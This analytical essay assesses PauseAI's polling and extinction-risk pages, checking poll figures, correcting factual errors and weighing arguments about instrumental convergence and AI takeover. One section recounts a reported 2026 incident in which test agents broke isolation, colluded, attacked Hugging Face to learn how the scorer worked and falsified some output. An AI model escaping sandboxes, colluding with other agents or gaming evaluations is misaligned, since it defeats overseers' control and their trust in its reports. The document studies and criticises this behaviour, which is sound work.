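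The neutral answers don't fully explain the gap either. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll (51 out of 76) and 74% in that version of YouGov's (60 out of 81). The two polls also drew on different pools of respondents, which may account for some of the difference. Both found at least twice as much support as opposition, so the safest summary is that more Americans favoured a pause than opposed it, though the size of the majority depended on the poll.

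PauseAI's 2024 preview build listed the Rethink Priorities result as 50% to 25%, but the January 2026 copy omits it. The remaining figures are higher. Support for a six-month pause was 69.1% in the Sentience Institute's poll, and support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66% in US polls by the Existential Risk Observatory. The page gives no reason for the removal. PauseAI kept a different Rethink Priorities poll and dropped the alarming survey of AI engineers, so the edits don't fit a simple pattern of deleting inconvenient results. Still, the later version gives a more favourable impression of public support for a pause.

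### What the public polls leave out

Rethink Priorities' poll also shows that people weren't thinking much about AI risk in 2023. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% said nuclear war and 4% said AI, the lowest share of the five specific threats. About 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about negative effects of AI. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, although 22% thought so for the next 50. The polling page includes none of these results. They suggest that support for regulation wasn't very strongly felt, though they don't contradict it, since people can approve of a safety rule without thinking about it much.

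The page has little on the benefits people expect from AI. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm and 31% more harm than good. In a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier, 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Monmouth offered fewer possible answers and described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Someone compiling polls could make the public look hopeful or fearful by choosing just one of these. PauseAI lists neither result, but it includes a German poll in which 40% expected AI's influence to be mixed.

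All 13 public polls come from Europe, North America or Australia. This matters because PauseAI wants an international agreement, and people elsewhere may feel differently. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that Gallup found more fear of the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The page therefore covers the places where PauseAI's message is likely to be most popular, and has nothing from China or India, whose governments would matter a great deal to any worldwide pause.

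### How the page compares with polls from 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls with their exact questions. Universities, news organisations and polling companies ran the polls, so their results are a useful check on those from campaign groups.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Too fast, slow down or stop | About right or keep the current pace | Too slow or speed up |
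|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | How quickly AI is advancing | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | How fast AI is developing in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | What companies should do about powerful AI | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% | 37% | 7% |
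| Fox News | 23–26 January | How quickly the use of AI is moving | 59% | 33% | 6% |

These results support PauseAI's claim that people favor slowing AI down by 72% to 8%. All five polls found a majority favoring caution, and no more than 8% wanted AI to move faster. Labow (2026) also reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

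But the size of the majority varies a lot. Quinnipiac and CBS News asked what companies should do in polls about a week apart, and found majorities of 77% and 55%. Their margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, are much too small to explain the 22-point gap. Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to agree and makes the restriction sound temporary. CBS News asked only about speed. PauseAI's page could accurately quote either percentage, but readers would learn little from it without seeing the question.

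Support for slowing AI is also weak evidence of support for a pause, because wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to stop. The 77% in Quinnipiac's poll consists of 47% who wanted companies to slow down and 30% who wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. The second position is close to what PauseAI campaigns for. In the CBS News poll, 43% wanted a slowdown and only 12% a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

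Some poll questions do get majority support for a pause. In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a bill to pause AI development until there are guardrails and to ban superintelligence. The bill combines the two measures, so the poll doesn't show how many voters would support each one separately.

The 2026 polls also show a party divide that PauseAI's summaries leave out. In the CBS News poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. The divide was smaller in AP-NORC's poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A campaigner who tells a Republican legislator that voters want a slowdown should know which poll the claim comes from.

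*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys of attitudes to AI in general and found more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose the middle answer. Because the middle group is so large, a headline could accurately report either that only 9% are mainly excited or that nearly half are not mainly concerned. People in that group may well see both serious risks and large benefits, an impression also given by YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

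## Checking the pages on AI risk

The polls show that many people are worried about AI, and PauseAI argues on its extinction page that they have good reason to be. In a February 2026 copy of the page, the argument has six main steps, some better supported than others.

| Step | PauseAI's claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | Researchers and executives see a serious risk of extinction | Evidence of opinion: a survey, nine quotations and a joint statement |
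| Powers | A superintelligence with internet access could hack computers, manipulate people, design a bioweapon or trigger a nuclear war | Argument |
| Alignment problem | Nobody knows how to make an AI want what people want, and humans have ruined the habitats of less intelligent animals without hating them | Evidence for the first half, analogy for the second |
| Instrumental convergence | Whatever its goal, an AI would seek resources, protect itself and resist changes to its goal | Argument, with links to a few cases |
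| Selection | If people keep trying new AI models, one will eventually try to preserve itself, and one is enough | Analogy with evolution |
| Switching it off | A superintelligence would behave well until it was sure it could get rid of us | Argument, with examples of AI systems deceiving people |

The page also addresses readers who expect researchers to solve the alignment problem. PauseAI argues that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could overthrow governments, so it wants democratic control as well as proof of safety. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about what an AI would want.

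### The aeroplane comparison

PauseAI asks whether readers would join a test flight if aeroplane engineers thought there was a 14% chance of a crash. The 14% is the mean from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, and PauseAI links this figure to building a superintelligence.

The survey question assumed only that machines outperform human workers, which is a weaker condition. In a separate question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

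This mistake could make the risk look smaller than the researchers thought it was. If superintelligence had a 60% chance of being built, and every extremely bad outcome came from it, an overall risk of 14% would mean a risk of 0.14 / 0.60, or about 23%, once it was built. That is only an illustration, since AI Impacts didn't ask for this figure.

PauseAI also misquotes the survey's "extremely bad" outcome as "very bad". The survey gave extinction only as an example of such an outcome, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that the question wasn't specifically about extinction.

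The surveyed researchers also disagreed with one another more than the comparison to engineers suggests. In the survey, 25% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. They were also judging the long-run effects of AI, including the benefits, and on average they gave good or extremely good outcomes a 50% chance, whereas a passenger on a test flight has much less to gain.

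The comparison with a plane would still hold after a correction. The median answer was 5%, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Nobody could opt out of the effects of a superintelligence the way a nervous passenger can choose not to fly.

### Errors and outdated statements

Several smaller statements in the February 2026 copy are wrong or out of date. PauseAI dates the open letter calling for a pause to April 2023, but the Future of Life Institute published it in March. PauseAI also says Microsoft owns 50% of OpenAI, but Microsoft's stake was about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

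The claim that DeepMind "has not publicly stated any plan to solve the Alignment problem" is a more serious error. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a long paper called *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The paper proposes training models to have the right goals, partly by using AI to help people supervise them. It also proposes monitoring models and restricting their access, so that one with the wrong goals could do little damage. Critics may doubt that this plan would work on a superintelligence, but DeepMind has stated it publicly.

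PauseAI similarly claims that Anthropic has no idea yet how to solve the problem. This claim has held up better, since Evan Hubinger said much the same in September 2026.

None of the nine quotations is dated. Stephen Hawking's is from 2014. Sam Altman's, which calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, is from a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed. PauseAI introduces Altman as the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, so readers will probably take the quotation as a recent admission. Bill Gates's seems to come from a March 2023 essay in which he asked whether a machine could decide that humans are a threat. He answered "possibly", but added that recent advances had not made the problem more urgent. PauseAI turns the question into a statement and leaves out the rest.

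PauseAI also says that in 2020 the average forecast for "weak AGI" was 2055 and that it "now sits at 2026", but it doesn't date the newer forecast.

### The attack on Hugging Face

PauseAI's most detailed example of a dangerous AI is ChaosGPT, a 2023 program built on GPT-4 that someone instructed to destroy humanity. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb and tweeted about it. The example shows that a person can give an AI a terrible goal, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would develop one by itself.

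There is much better evidence from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what happened, and the research group METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

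This supports PauseAI's warnings that AI systems could hack computers, pursue goals that nobody intended and hide what they are doing. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained some falsified output, though only in small tests.

Other findings fit PauseAI's account less well. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, which an AI that always put its own survival first wouldn't do.

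The investigation covered only about a week of activity, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activities that led to the attack began earlier, in May, and OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring.

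The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". The attack happened too late for the February copy, but it would now be a far better example than ChaosGPT.

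### Would almost any goal lead to a takeover?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. PauseAI's examples are an AI whose goal is to calculate pi and one whose goal is to cure cancer. More computers could help either one, and a shutdown would keep it from finishing its work.

Researchers in the 2022 survey read a version of the argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and 82% of respondents said it pointed to an at least moderately important problem. But only 27% thought that working on that problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

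Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to seek it.
- They would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control.

The philosopher Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. PauseAI gives a reasonable argument that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but extinction requires something like the stronger claim that an AI would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

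Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If its preferences are ordered at random, shutdown will come first only one time in ten, so the agent will avoid it in the other nine.

Thorstad objects that training doesn't set preferences at random. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to choose a crime. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about trained AI systems, though it doesn't show that they are safe.

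Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, makes a simpler objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She says that taking over the universe might help her find romance, but it would be too difficult to be worth considering, and the same could be true of an AI. For example, an AI might care about only one goal and have a 90% chance of achieving it by ordinary means. If a successful takeover would guarantee the goal and a failed attempt would rule it out, the AI should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90%.

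The best reply is that a takeover would be much easier for a superintelligence than for a person. An AI with no reason to try at one level of ability might have a good reason at a higher one. Grace accepts that it would probably be easier, but asks whether it would be easy enough to make an absurd plan the best one, and nobody knows the answer.

That reply doesn't answer Thorstad, because an AI that cared enough about people wouldn't take over even if it were easy. The disagreement is then about whether developers can make an AI care. Thorstad offers evidence that language models understand morality, and reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that they were going beyond their tasks, and did it anyway. A model's answer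 to a moral question is therefore weak evidence of how it will act. Cheating on a test is still very far from disempowering humanity, so there is much better evidence for the second claim than for the third.

### Is one rogue AI enough?

PauseAI's argument from evolution starts with a fair description of how AI models differ from animals. AI models don't reproduce by themselves; people copy the useful ones and discard the rest. But PauseAI also says that evolution always favours things that preserve themselves. That doesn't follow if people do the selecting, because they could discard any model that resisted shutdown. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* makes the more cautious claim that evolutionary dynamics suggest AI systems will become harder to control as they spread.

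PauseAI then says that even if almost every AI behaves well, "a single rogue AI is all it takes". This leaves out the premise that the rogue AI could overpower everyone else, including all the AI systems that behave well.

Having many AI systems can make it likely that at least one goes rogue, but it doesn't make a rogue system powerful enough to take over. In an invented example where each of 5,000 systems independently has a 0.1% chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. But if each rogue system has only a one-in-a-million chance of taking over, the chance of a takeover is about 0.0005%.

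Grace gives several reasons to doubt that intelligence alone would be enough. Humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge and build on it over generations, so a genius in the Stone Age would have had little power. Building the first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with some of the world's best scientists. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would still be far less capable than a whole society.

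PauseAI mentions some advantages that could help fill the gap. An AI could think much faster than people, run in many places at once and cooperate with copies of itself. But the well-behaved systems would have the same advantages. PauseAI summarises a separate page, *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, as saying that a takeover becomes very likely as AI surpasses human abilities. The extinction page should at least state that its conclusion depends on this claim.

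The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to the missing premise. Together, the agents did things none of them could have done alone, and more than half of those on the message board joined the attack. This is a reason not to count on well-behaved AI systems to stop a rogue one, since systems with similar training may go wrong together. It also means "a single rogue AI" may be the wrong thing to worry about.

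### The page rebutting sceptics

PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* summarises a paper by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts p(doom) close to 100%. The page answers six objections: that there is plenty of time to prepare, that AI can't have human-like abilities, that it can't have its own goals, that it won't gain uncontrolled power, that it will naturally share human values, and that regulation will prevent the risks. It states each objection in one or two sentences and replies in two to four.

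PauseAI summarises the first objection fairly. It mentions failed predictions of rapid progress, and its reply that progress has been fast has held up. Other summaries present objections that are easy to refute. Grace and Thorstad ask how strongly AI would pursue its goals and how much power it could gain, without claiming that it cannot have goals or dangerous abilities. PauseAI answers neither question. On uncontrolled power, it replies that AI will probably outgrow human control eventually, which the sceptics dispute.

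One reply also says that continued progress makes powerful AI "inevitable at some point", which is awkward for PauseAI, a group that exists to persuade governments to stop that progress.

The list leaves out some of the most common objections. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines three from the popular media: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as misinformation and biased algorithms; that the real danger comes from human failings; and that people would have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. PauseAI's page doesn't mention the distraction argument, although there is a reasonable answer to it. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation.

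PauseAI has improved the page in one respect. In November 2025, PauseAI gave only theoretical support for its claim that AI could develop its own goals. By May 2026, it had added a mention of AI systems seeking power without being trained to, and a link to a case of attempted self-preservation.

The conclusion says that sceptical arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning", which six short exchanges can't establish. It ends more modestly, calling for further debate and saying it seems unwise to dismiss the risks outright. The page is a usable list of replies to simple objections but a poor guide to what informed sceptics think.

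PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments*, a draft in a preview build, is more dismissive, though of people who don't act rather than people who doubt the risk. The group accepts that some reasons for not joining the campaign may be valid, but calls them "mostly excuses".

### Do warnings of extinction persuade people to act?

Even an accurate argument might not win support for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored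 lowest.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". The scores are also relative, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. The test measured what people found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to abstract dangers, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

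The authors work for organisations that want more public pressure over AI risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings of extinction look ineffective. But they ran their test before the Hugging Face attack and the public debate of September 2026, which may have made the danger seem less abstract. More attention doesn't necessarily mean more support, though, and Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's warning that month as either a publicity blunder or marketing for Anthropic through fear.

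Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children first. They hope this will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit it might produce only minor measures such as parental controls. The policies they list don't include a pause in AI development, so even a successful campaign might not achieve what PauseAI wants.
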